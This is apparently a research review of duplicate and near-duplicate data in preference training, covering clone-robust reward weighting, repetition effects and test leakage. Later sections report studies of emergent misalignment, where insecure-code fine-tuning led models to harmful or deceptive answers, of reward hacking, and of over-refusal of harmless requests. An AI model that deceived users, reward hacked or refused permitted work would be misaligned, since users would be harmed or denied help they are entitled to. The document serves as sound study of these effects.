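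A language model now writes two more versions of C. Everyone finds them exactly as good as the original, so all three versions tie.

| Answer | Average win rate, three answers | With two copies of C added | If the three versions of C share one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

B overtakes A even though nobody changed their mind. Three of A's four opponents are now versions of C, which A only ties with and B beats easily. With just one extra copy, A and B would both have averaged about 0.57. As the number of copies grows, A's average approaches 0.5 and B's approaches 0.7, which are their results against C.

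Counting each of the three versions as a third of an opponent, and leaving out comparisons between them, gives them the combined weight of a single answer. A's average is then (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 again, and the original order returns.

The fitted scores show the same reversal. With three answers, the best fit gives A a score of 0.27, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.27. These scores predict that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. The real shares are 70% and 50%, so both predictions are wrong, but each pair adds up to 120%. With the copies included, B scores 0.16 points higher than A. If A and B start out equally likely and the training strength k is 3, the trained model gives A 2.3 times as often as B without the copies, but gives B 1.6 times as often as A with them.

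This reversal depends on the ten people disagreeing in a way that no single scale can describe. If the Bradley–Terry model were true of them, A beating B 70% of the time and B beating C 70% of the time would imply that A beats C about 84% of the time. The fit would then recover the true scores however many copies of C there were. Here A only ties with C, so no set of scores matches all three comparisons, and adding copies of C changes which scores fit best.

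Replacing split votes with majority labels doesn't help. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, and that the learned reward then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, A's average would fall from 0.75 to 0.63 when the copies are added, and B's would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

### A definition for answers that are only nearly the same

Two generated answers are rarely identical, so Tideman's test needs adapting. Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a point in space, such as its embedding, and treat a new answer as an approximate clone if it lies very close to an existing one. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one gives the pair scores within δ of each other and changes no existing answer's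 score by more than δ.

This condition is stricter than Tideman's test because it protects every score, not just the winner. It applies only when the data are representative, meaning that the share of people who prefer one answer to another is the same in the data as in the population. With fewer comparisons, a near-copy can add useful new evidence about what people think, so the scores should change.

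Standard Bradley–Terry training fails the test. The proof uses three groups, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, that rank three answers A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A respectively. Annotators choose their favourite over their second choice only 91% of the time. Counting half a point for each answer's tie with itself, A's win rates add up to 1.59, B's to 1.50 and C's to 1.41. Adding one exact copy of C puts B ahead of A, 2.14 to 2.04. Because the copy is identical to the original, no stricter definition of closeness could rule this case out.

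Exact copies are easy to handle by combining their records before training. Extending this to near-copies would require a threshold for how close two answers must be, and a tiny difference in distance could then determine whether they count once or twice. Procaccia and colleagues wanted a method in which an answer's influence changes gradually with distance.

### Weighting answers by how much space they represent

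Their solution gives each answer a weight w(a). The developer first chooses a space S that is meant to contain all possible answers. The weight w(a) is the fraction of S that lies closer to a than to any other answer in the data, so the weights add up to 1. An answer in a crowded region gets a small weight because most of the surrounding space is closer to its neighbours.

In the paper's example, S is a square with sides of length 1, and there are answers at three of its corners. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1) raises the total weight near the (1, 1) corner from 0.375 to 0.42. The weights of the other two answers fall only slightly, to 0.34 at (0, 0) and 0.24 at (1, 0). If every answer counted equally, the share near (1, 1) would have risen from one third to half.

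The training objective then becomes

Loss = −Σ w(a) w(b) p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)²,

where the first sum runs over every ordered pair of answers. The second sum is a regulariser, a penalty on large scores, and λ sets its strength. It guarantees that there is exactly one best set of scores. For each answer a, the first-order condition is now

Σ w(b) p(a, b) = λ r(a) + Σ w(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)), summing over b.

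The left-hand side is a's weighted average win rate, and the fit ranks answers by it. The weight of a cancels out of its own condition, so the weights determine how much each answer counts as an opponent. An answer in a crowded region still gets a score that reflects its own results.

When the answers are evenly spread through S, the weights are equal and the method gives the same scores as ordinary training. Otherwise, it estimates the result ordinary training would produce if the data contained every possible answer in S, using the nearest real answer in place of each missing one.

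Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' preferences change smoothly. Formally, there must be a constant K such that no annotator's scores for two answers differ by more than K times the distance between them. The proof changes the old problem into the new one in three steps:

1. Adding a clone very close to an existing answer takes only a little weight from the other answers.
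2. If the clone had exactly the same win rates as the original, dividing the original's weight between them would leave every score unchanged.
3. The clone's real win rates differ slightly from the original's, but because preferences are smooth, this changes the loss only slightly.

The regulariser then ensures that a small change in the loss means a small change in the scores. The proven limit on the change in scores shrinks with the square root of the distance, so making a copy 100 times closer makes the limit only ten times tighter. The limit also loosens as λ or the smallest weight shrinks. Because ε can depend on which answers are already present, the theorem doesn't give developers one safe distance for every prompt.

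### A test with descriptions of Paris

The paper also contains a small experiment on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played the annotators, following instructions about what it liked:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
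| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

These are the same rankings, in the same proportions, as in the proof. Procaccia and colleagues made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they chose the topic of each description at random from food, art and romance. For the second, they added restaurants as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to about half.

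The researchers converted the descriptions to embeddings, trained small neural networks to score them, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art came first when the data included restaurants. For weighted training, they estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube in the embedding space and finding the nearest description to each. With these weights, the average scores for the three topics stayed about the same when restaurants were included. Romance also stayed first when they used a space closer to the real descriptions.

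The experiment shows that the reversal can occur under some of the imperfect conditions of real training. Each description appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes reliable win rates for every pair, and a neural network can't choose each score freely. It is much weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4o mini was following tastes that the researchers had arranged in a circle, the pattern most likely to cause problems. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic. A description of restaurants is also a rather loose copy of a description of food.

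### Other ways to divide the weight

In the example with the square, the new answer gets a weight of 0.395, while its close neighbour in the corner keeps only 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that near-identical items can receive completely different weights. They also point out that the weights can jump. As the new answer moves towards the corner, the old answer's weight shrinks towards zero, but once the two coincide, they split their region equally. The weights also depend on the space S, which the developer has to choose somewhat arbitrarily.

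The unequal split of weight between two near-copies has little effect on a learned reward. The copies have almost the same win rates, so another answer's average hardly depends on which one gets more weight. The split could matter more if the heavier copy had only a few noisy comparisons, or if a developer used the weights for something else, such as choosing which answers to show to annotators.

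Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed their own weights mainly for combining test scores, where several similar tests can dominate an average. They draw a ball of radius r around each item. Every point covered by at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among all the items within distance r. An item's weight is its share of the votes:

w(a) = (1/V) ∫ 1/n(z) dz, over all points z in the ball around a.

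Here V is the total volume the balls cover, and n(z) is the number of items within r of z. Near-copies now get nearly equal weights, and adding one has almost no effect on items more than 2r away.

In return, items at a moderate distance can lose weight. Suppose two answers each have a weight of 0.5, and their balls overlap by half. Adding an exact copy of one answer raises the combined weight of that answer and its copy to 0.56, and further copies could raise the combined weight to almost 0.67. With the method of Procaccia and colleagues, an exact copy leaves the combined weight unchanged. So a reward fitted with the ball weights could still shift when somebody adds a copy, but only up to a limit.

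Berriaud and Wattenhofer show why it is hard for a rule to treat near-copies equally while preventing clones from reducing their neighbours' weight. If one answer is far from a tight cluster of three, then by symmetry it should get half the weight and the cluster the other half. If the three clustered answers are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. But if two of them almost coincide, and copies must share the weight of a single answer, those two should get 1/8 each and the third 1/4. As the cluster shrinks towards a point, all three become near-copies, yet the third still has twice the weight of each of the others. A rule that treats near-copies equally therefore has to let clones reduce their neighbours' weight somewhat.

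In later work on coordinated posting, Berriaud and colleagues replace volumes with graphs. For a given distance threshold, they connect every pair of items at least that close. Items form a group if they are connected to each other and to exactly the same other items. Each group gets an equal share of the weight, which its members divide equally. An item's final weight is its average weight over all thresholds from zero up to a maximum.

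Suppose A, B and C are far apart, the three versions of C are 0.05 from each other, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 0.5. At the lowest tenth of the thresholds, all five answers are separate and each gets a fifth of the weight. At the rest, the versions of C form one group, which gets a third of the weight. On average, A and B get 0.32 each and the versions of C share 0.36. If we count self-comparisons as ties, the weighted win rates are 0.56 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.44 for C. This matches the original order without anyone having to decide whether answers 0.05 apart count as copies.

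Berriaud and colleagues also prove a limit on the influence of near-copies that doesn't depend on how many there are. If all the copies lie within a distance ρ of the original, their total weight can't exceed the weight that the original and its neighbourhood had before the attack, plus 2m²ρ/α, where m is the number of items before the attack and α is the maximum threshold. This assumes that all thresholds count equally. The limit is often too loose to be useful. In the paper's demonstration, with 26 posts and a ρ/α of 0.05, the extra term is about 68, although the total weight can't exceed 1 anyway.

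In the demonstration, an attacker adds 20 variants of one post, which would take up nearly half of an unweighted feed. Weighting the posts reduces the campaign's share to about that of a few independent posts. But it also reduces the influence of six similar posts from unconnected users.

| Scheme | How an answer gains weight | Effect of an exact copy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procaccia and colleagues | By being the nearest answer to more of the space | The two versions share the original weight | The developer must choose the space, and near-copies can get unequal weights |
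| Berriaud and Wattenhofer | By receiving votes from nearby points | Equal weights, with some taken from neighbours | Volumes are hard to calculate |
| Berriaud and colleagues | By belonging to a small group at many thresholds | Equal weights, with some taken from close neighbours | The proven limit on influence can be very loose |

Another approach, the maximal lottery, doesn't use scores. It gives each answer a probability of being chosen, set so that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Halpern and colleagues explain that exact clones don't affect it, but approximate clones can, however close they are. Suppose an answer and its paraphrase both beat every other answer. If 50.1% of people prefer the paraphrase to the original, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. This change might not bother anyone, since the advice is the same, but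 it shows how sensitive the method is to tiny differences.

### What the weights cost

Computation is less of an obstacle for some of these schemes than for others. To estimate the weights that Procaccia and colleagues use, a program finds the nearest answer to each of many random points. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, so a dataset like it would require about 26 billion distance calculations at 100,000 points per prompt, which a single graphics chip can handle. The Paris experiment required more computation for its size because it had up to 2,000 answers to one prompt.

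Exact ball weights are much harder to calculate because n overlapping balls can divide the space into as many as 2^n regions. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore estimate them by sampling too. For 100 answers, their formula requires about 415 million samples per answer to guarantee with 95% confidence that every weight is within 0.01 of its true value. An error of 0.01 is as large as the average weight. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice because the formula covers the worst case.

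Shared volume also shrinks quickly in high dimensions as balls move apart. In 1,500 dimensions, which is typical for embeddings, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume. Paraphrases could easily be further apart and would then barely share any weight. The graph method avoids this problem because it depends only on the distances between answers. It is also exact and fairly fast, because the graph changes only when the threshold passes one of those distances. Four answers have six pairwise distances, so there are at most seven graphs to examine.

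### When the distance is wrong

All three schemes assume that someone has supplied a sensible measure of the distance between answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer then has to specify when two answers count as close, rather than find duplicates.

Embeddings are a risky choice here because they can place opposites close together. In the tests by Frias, the instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which puts them only about 0.28 apart if the embeddings have length 1. If an annotator picks the right instruction 99 times out of 100, their scores for the two differ by about 4.6. The constant K in the theorem would then have to be at least 16. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be useful only for much closer copies.

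Still, wrongly down-weighting those two instructions as near-copies does less damage than wrongly deleting one of them. Deletion also removes the annotators' judgements about that instruction. With weighting, both stay in the data and each gets a score from its own comparisons, though comparisons with them count for less in the scores of other answers. This seems a good reason to prefer weights to deletion when a developer doesn't fully trust the embeddings.

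Weighting by space also gives more weight to strange answers. A garbled or irrelevant answer may be alone in a large region, so the method of Procaccia and colleagues could give it more weight as an opponent than several sensible answers combined. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, the cube in the Paris experiment probably contained many points that correspond to no reasonable description of Paris, and those points still affected the weights.

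It's also debatable whether repeats should always count for less. If the opponents are typical outputs of the current model, an answer's unweighted win rate measures how often people would prefer it to what they would otherwise have got. A developer who wants to improve on the model's usual answers could reasonably let common answers count for more. Giving repeats less weight makes more sense if the number of versions is an accident of sampling, or if the developer wants the ranking to stay the same when a different model supplies the alternatives.

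A stable score may still misrepresent the population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average score from comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two kinds of annotator. Suppose answer a wins a third of its comparisons with b. Everybody might pick a one time in three, or half the population might almost never pick a while the other half picks it two times in three. The average preference for b could be far stronger in the second case, but both cases produce the same data, and removing the effect of clones doesn't help to tell them apart.

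### Reward models that generalise across prompts

The theorem about average win rates assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score millions of possible answers, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Rules that always hold for the idealised version can then fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the lower-ranked answer.

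As a toy example, suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by a learned number. Everybody ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer, including the one with the biggest difference in length, so the best fit rewards length. The model therefore ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, though everybody ranked them the other way round. Real reward models use far more information, but fitting them also requires compromises between comparisons.

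Sharing parameters could make clones either less or more harmful. A model that scores similar texts similarly will give near-copies similar scores without any special weights, which meets half of the definition of robustness. But adding the copies may still change the model's scores for other answers, as it did for the networks in the Paris experiment. Many near-copies on one prompt also add many similar comparisons, which could change how the model scores answers to unrelated prompts. The Paris experiment couldn't test for this because it used only one prompt.

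Real datasets are also much sparser than the theory assumes. Annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, and many answers appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results if each item is a prompt paired with an answer, but they haven't proved it. They suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one option, which would give each option more comparisons. The developer would then have to decide which answers belong together, and a bad grouping could combine answers that annotators value very differently.

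## What does leftover redundancy do to training and to test results?

Even careful deduplication usually leaves some repeats in a dataset. This residual redundancy can change what a model learns and can make the model look better in tests than it is.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer trains one model on 10,000 distinct preference pairs and another on 1,000, and the first does better. The first model's data covered a wider range of cases, but it also trained for ten times as many steps, so the developer can't tell which of these helped. A fairer comparison would train the second model on its 1,000 pairs ten times over. Both models would then train for the same number of steps, and only the number of distinct pairs would differ. The 1,000 pairs should be a random sample of the 10,000, because hand-picked pairs may also be of higher quality.

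A developer who has run out of data instead needs to know whether to keep training on what they have. Answering that requires comparing ten passes over 1,000 pairs with one pass over the same pairs.

Near-duplicates fall between repeats and new examples. Kazdan and colleagues' results on translated web texts suggest that more capable models may treat a paraphrase more like a copy. Experiments with exact copies may therefore overstate the effect of paraphrases, especially in small models.

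### What pretraining research found

The earliest evidence comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that deduplicating the training text improved language models, and Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating part of the data could make models worse. Other researchers found that training on the same text for about four epochs (passes through the data) was nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text.

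Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tried to reconcile such results. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for between 1 and 16 epochs and defined the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the total number the model sees, counting repeats, and U_eq is the number of distinct tokens that would produce the same loss in a single epoch. An η of 1 means repeats are as useful as new text, and 0 means they add nothing. With two epochs, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. With eight, it was about 0.65 for models that saw the most text relative to their size, but zero or below for those that saw the least.

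With the same total and distinct counts, loss was also higher when the repeats were concentrated on fewer samples. A value dataset can easily have this pattern, with hundreds of restatements of honesty and one mention of saving face. But Chai and Xiong measured how well models predict web text, so their numbers don't carry over directly to value data.

### More prompts or more answers?

With preference data, a developer can spend a fixed annotation budget on more prompts or on more answers to each prompt. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared the two. They started from HH-RLHF, which has two answers per prompt, and had two other language models write more. They then trained models either to imitate the top-ranked answer or to learn the whole ranking. Each dataset in this table has 48,000 answers, and the results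 are average scores from a reward model:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | OPT-1.3B, imitation | OPT-1.3B, ranking | LLaMA-7B, imitation | LLaMA-7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 52.63 | 53.78 | 54.63 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 54.18 | 54.67 | 55.53 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 55.06 | 55.30 | 56.13 | 57.50 |

More answers per prompt gave better results in every column. All the models trained for 4,000 steps, which meets part of the standard, but the quality of their data varied. The best of four answers tends to be better than the best of two, so a model that imitates the top answer gets better examples, as Song and colleagues suggest. Equal numbers of answers also don't mean equal numbers of comparisons, since 12,000 prompts with four answers each allow 72,000 pairs, while 24,000 prompts with two each allow only 24,000. And a reward model ranked the answers, so the study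 gives little evidence about how people would have spent their labelling time.

In the same experiments, Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test of repetition by varying the number of prompts while keeping four answers per prompt and 4,000 training steps. Going from 1,500 prompts to 24,000 raised the ranking-trained OPT model's score from 52.28 to 55.96, and LLaMA's from 55.25 to 57.26. The smaller sets were repeated far more often over those steps, so distinct prompts seem to help. But the gains shrink quickly. Doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000 raised OPT's score by only 0.66 points and lowered LLaMA's by 0.24, though LLaMA had only one training run per setting.

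Song and colleagues also tried choosing prompts that overlapped less. They began with 6,000 prompts and added another 6,000, either at random or by favouring prompts that shared few word sequences with existing ones. The second method scored 0.07 to 0.87 points higher in five of six comparisons and 0.44 points lower in the sixth. The comparison is fair because the datasets were the same size, but it is a weak test because the selection raised their measure of prompt diversity by only about 5%.

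*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, found less benefit in reusing prompts. Its team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the four answers to each prompt in more ways. Average performance barely changed, and scores on three tests fell slightly. This may be partly because the extra pairs contain little new information, since a ranking of four answers already determines all six pairs. The studies also used different measures, as Song and colleagues used a reward model's scores, while the Tulu team averaged benchmarks that included mathematics and factual knowledge.

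The Tulu team saw gains from adding unique prompts, but the larger datasets would also have meant more training steps unless the team adjusted for this. A better-controlled comparison tested 100,000 prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning against unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results. Repeating prompts across training stages may therefore make results slightly worse, though the team's best mixture included both kinds.

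### Why smaller preference datasets sometimes win

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that enlarging a preference dataset often failed to improve reward models on RewardBench, a broad test of whether they prefer the better answer. In one case, training on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset produced better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Greater repetition in the larger dataset could explain this, but so could its different content. Shen and colleagues conclude that relevance to the task may matter more than size.

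They also compared two training sets of the same size. One contained only pairs whose two answers had a cosine similarity below 0.8, and the other was a random sample. The more distinct answers often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. This comparison concerns redundancy within a pair, so it doesn't show what happens when many pairs repeat the same lesson.

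Duplication can also have effects that accuracy doesn't measure. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the reward models kept most of their accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards one half. Copied votes can similarly change the gap between a model's scores for two answers without changing which answer scores higher. A benchmark that checks only the order would show no difference, but the size of the gap affects reinforcement learning.

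In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a preference dataset called UltraMix from five public ones. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five, from the Tulu 3 project, and gives better results on key benchmarks. Deduplication may not be the cause, because they removed noisy examples along with redundant ones and also selected for good prompts. In four of the five source datasets, a reward model agreed with the recorded preference only 70–80% of the time, so removing bad labels could explain much of the gain. To separate the causes, someone would have to remove the same number of examples for redundancy alone, for noise alone, and at random.

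### When many repeats beat new examples

The study closest to the fair design used reasoning data, and its results favour repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written solutions to problems. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates with one example per update. The smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, which kept quality about the same. The last three columns give average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

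| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that even 400 examples repeated 128 times gave better results than 51,200 examples seen once. The best number of repeats depended on the model, and the smallest model lost most of its gain when they repeated the data further. They had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch on the full set, which should have favoured the single-epoch runs.

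Part of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers. The Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Repetition seems to have taught the models a way of working through problems using abilities they mostly already had.

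Something similar could happen with value data. A few hundred examples, repeated often, might teach a model to consider everyone a decision affects before giving advice. But the model can't learn a consideration from repetition if none of the examples mentions it. Repetition may also have a drawback that doesn't show up in mathematics tests. The models became more confident in their predictions with each epoch, even as those predictions fitted held-out examples less well. On a question where people reasonably disagree, extra confidence could lead the model to give one view almost every time.

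### Restating a value on purpose

Some important behaviours appear in few training examples. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 examples teach a model not to reveal a stranger's home address. Adding nine copies of each would give the rule ten times the weight in training. Writing 180 new examples about different situations would do about the same, and would also show the model where the rule applies. Copying takes less work, but if all 20 examples are about celebrities, copies won't teach the model to protect a neighbour's address.

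Developers who teach values through synthetic documents usually restate those values in varied forms. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a common method, which divides a single account of the desired values into specific targets. A language model then writes many documents that each reinforce some of these targets, with different formats, scenarios and framings. Related work on data preparation also recommends deduplication. Here, deduplication would remove repeated text but keep the repeated values, which are the purpose of the data.

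Such documents can affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Anthropic calls the quality and diversity of training data crucial for teaching Claude its values, and reports gains from simple variations such as adding descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need to use. Both results support restating values in varied ways, but neither shows how many distinct documents it takes to teach a value.

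More documents don't guarantee a deeper effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers generated about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) as helpful for alignment. They hoped a model trained on these documents could learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned in other ways, but the documents didn't give this protection. The researchers had filtered both document types and document ideas for diversity, so duplication among the documents probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

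Repetition can also have side effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) typically used 40,000 documents to teach a model a single false claim, such as bad advice about baking cakes. The training biased the model's internal activity towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias but also affected how far the model accepted the claim. A developer teaching a model a real value might face the same trade-off between getting the model to adopt the value and limiting the bias.

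A fair test of restatement would need matched documents. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used the same pipeline and language model to write two matched collections, one about Claude's constitution and the other about a fictional handbook on careful work. The handbook has a similar structure and tone but no ethical content, which helps to separate the effect of the values from that of polished synthetic writing. The same approach could produce two collections about the same values, one with 50,000 distinct documents and the other with 1,000 documents each repeated 50 times.

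### When safety examples crowd out helpfulness

Reinforcing an important behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, can go too far. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes increasing the harmful requests used as starting points from 50 to 465. This produced 1,539 refusal examples but nearly doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless requests. The share of general data also fell from about 49% to 10.6%, so the model had more refusals and proportionally fewer ordinary conversations to learn from.

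The team then kept the refusals fixed and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The rate of wrongly refused requests ranged from 5.4% to 21.2%, without a steady trend. If the low share of general data had been the whole problem, adding more should have reduced wrong refusals more consistently. This comparison isn't fully controlled either, because the larger mixtures probably also had more training steps. With 1,819 safety and helpfulness examples held constant, the full dataset would have grown from about 2,000 examples to 4,500.

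Other studies report a similar trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that as more safety examples were added, safety improved less and less and models refused more harmless requests. In *DataRx* (2026), a few well-chosen examples substantially reduced harmful answers from models fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. If a model learns most of the lesson from the first examples, repeats may mainly make it more cautious. But both studies varied the amount of safety data, so they can't distinguish the effect of repeated examples from that of additional distinct ones.

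Some repeated content may do more harm than you would expect from the number of examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. Models trained only on reasons wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests, whether the training data included 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. Refusal statements tend to be short and alike, whereas reasons have to fit the request. Models may learn to give a stock refusal to anything that looks dangerous, although the experiment didn't vary repetition separately from content.

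### What emergent misalignment says about data size

Emergent misalignment offers another way to study repetition, because the training examples all demonstrate the same narrow behavior. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

The length of training seems to matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear late, after a model had nearly learned the coding task. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented the effect for one epoch by suppressing some of a model's internal features, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued. A dataset of 6,000 examples would therefore be hard to compare with one of 500, because a single pass through the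 larger one trains the model on 12 times as many examples.

Even training models for the same number of steps may not make a comparison fair, since a model can memorise a small dataset faster than a large one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found none that produced a strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. It therefore makes sense to compare models both after the same number of steps and at the same loss.

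Mixing in good examples can hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On general questions, even models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time. When the system prompt mentioned coding, the rates were much higher:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
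|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of bad examples raised the rate by less than three percentage points. So a small, repetitive part of a dataset can have a large effect in situations that resemble it, and a general test would miss that effect. But these experiments varied the share of bad examples, so they don't show whether 1,000 distinct examples do more damage than 100 examples repeated ten times.

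Differences in data quality can also make results misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples could almost immediately undo misalignment, but much of this effect came from response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Comparisons between repeated and distinct examples would need the same check, because paraphrases often differ in length from the originals.

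A minimum dataset size doesn't solve the problem either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only datasets with 4,000 or more examples, to reduce the chance that a weak effect reflects a lack of data. This is a reasonable precaution, but 4,000 rows could still contain only a few hundred distinct lessons. A single training run is also weak evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints (saved versions of models) and found that safety results varied with the number of epochs, the dataset and the base model.

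### How shared duplicates inflate test scores

Developers test a model on examples they have kept out of training, to estimate how well it will handle new ones. If a test example has a near-duplicate in the training data, the model may succeed by remembering the answer. Let q be the share of such leaked examples in the test set, a the model's accuracy on new examples and b its accuracy on leaked ones. The measured accuracy is

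(1 − q)a + qb,

which exceeds the true figure by q(b − a). If 9% of the examples leak, and a model gets all of those right but only 75% of the others, its measured accuracy is about 77.3%. A gain of 2.3 points is large enough to change which of two methods looks better. It also favours models that memorise more, so the error needn't affect every model equally.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, split 148,211 preference pairs into training, validation and test sets, plus a final set of 24,806 pairs for confirming their results. After normalising the prompts, they removed every pair in the final set whose prompt also appeared in another set. This removed 2,245 pairs, or about 9% of the final set.

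Most of the overlap wasn't with the training data:

| Set sharing the prompt | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|
| Training | 121 |
| Validation | 904 |
| Test | 1,252 |
| Any of the three | 2,245 |

If the model had been right on all 121 pairs with training prompts instead of three quarters of them, its accuracy would have risen by only about 0.1 points. Overlap with the other two sets is a less direct problem. If a developer uses those sets to choose settings, the final results are no longer fully independent of that choice. Exact matching would have missed paraphrased prompts, so the real overlap may have been larger.

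Some overlap is unsurprising because about 89% of the final set came from two versions of the same dataset, UltraFeedback. A developer who trains a model on one such version and tests it on another may be testing it on questions it has already seen.

Training data can also overlap with public benchmarks. UltraFeedback originally included questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the Tulu team used a version without them. Wang and colleagues removed pairs that overlapped with their test sets when cleaning data for reward models. The pool that Lin and colleagues describe includes material from RewardBench and RM-Bench, two tests of reward models. A developer who trains on benchmark items can't use them as an independent test.

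A high score alone doesn't prove leakage. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training a Llama model on the Tulu preference data raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.8, while training on UltraFeedback raised it to 50.3. The larger gain came from Tulu, the project that had removed the TruthfulQA questions from its data. To establish leakage, a developer has to compare the training items with the test items, or compare scores with and without the suspect items.

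### Splitting by groups of similar prompts

Randomly splitting a dataset with many near-duplicates almost guarantees overlap between the training and test sets. If 80% of the examples go into training and 20% into testing, a test example with m near-duplicates elsewhere in the dataset has at least one of them in the training data with probability 1 − 0.2^m. This is 80% for one near-duplicate, 96% for two and over 99% for three. ValuePrism has a cluster of 732 situations about stealing bread, so any test situation from that cluster would almost certainly have hundreds of similar situations in the training data.

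A grouped split avoids this by putting each group of related examples entirely in training or entirely in testing. The developer first groups prompts that match after normalisation, then adds paraphrases and prompts that came from the same original question or template. Qi and colleagues split their rewritten survey questions this way. Lin and colleagues also kept matching prompts together when they divided their final set into calibration and evaluation parts.

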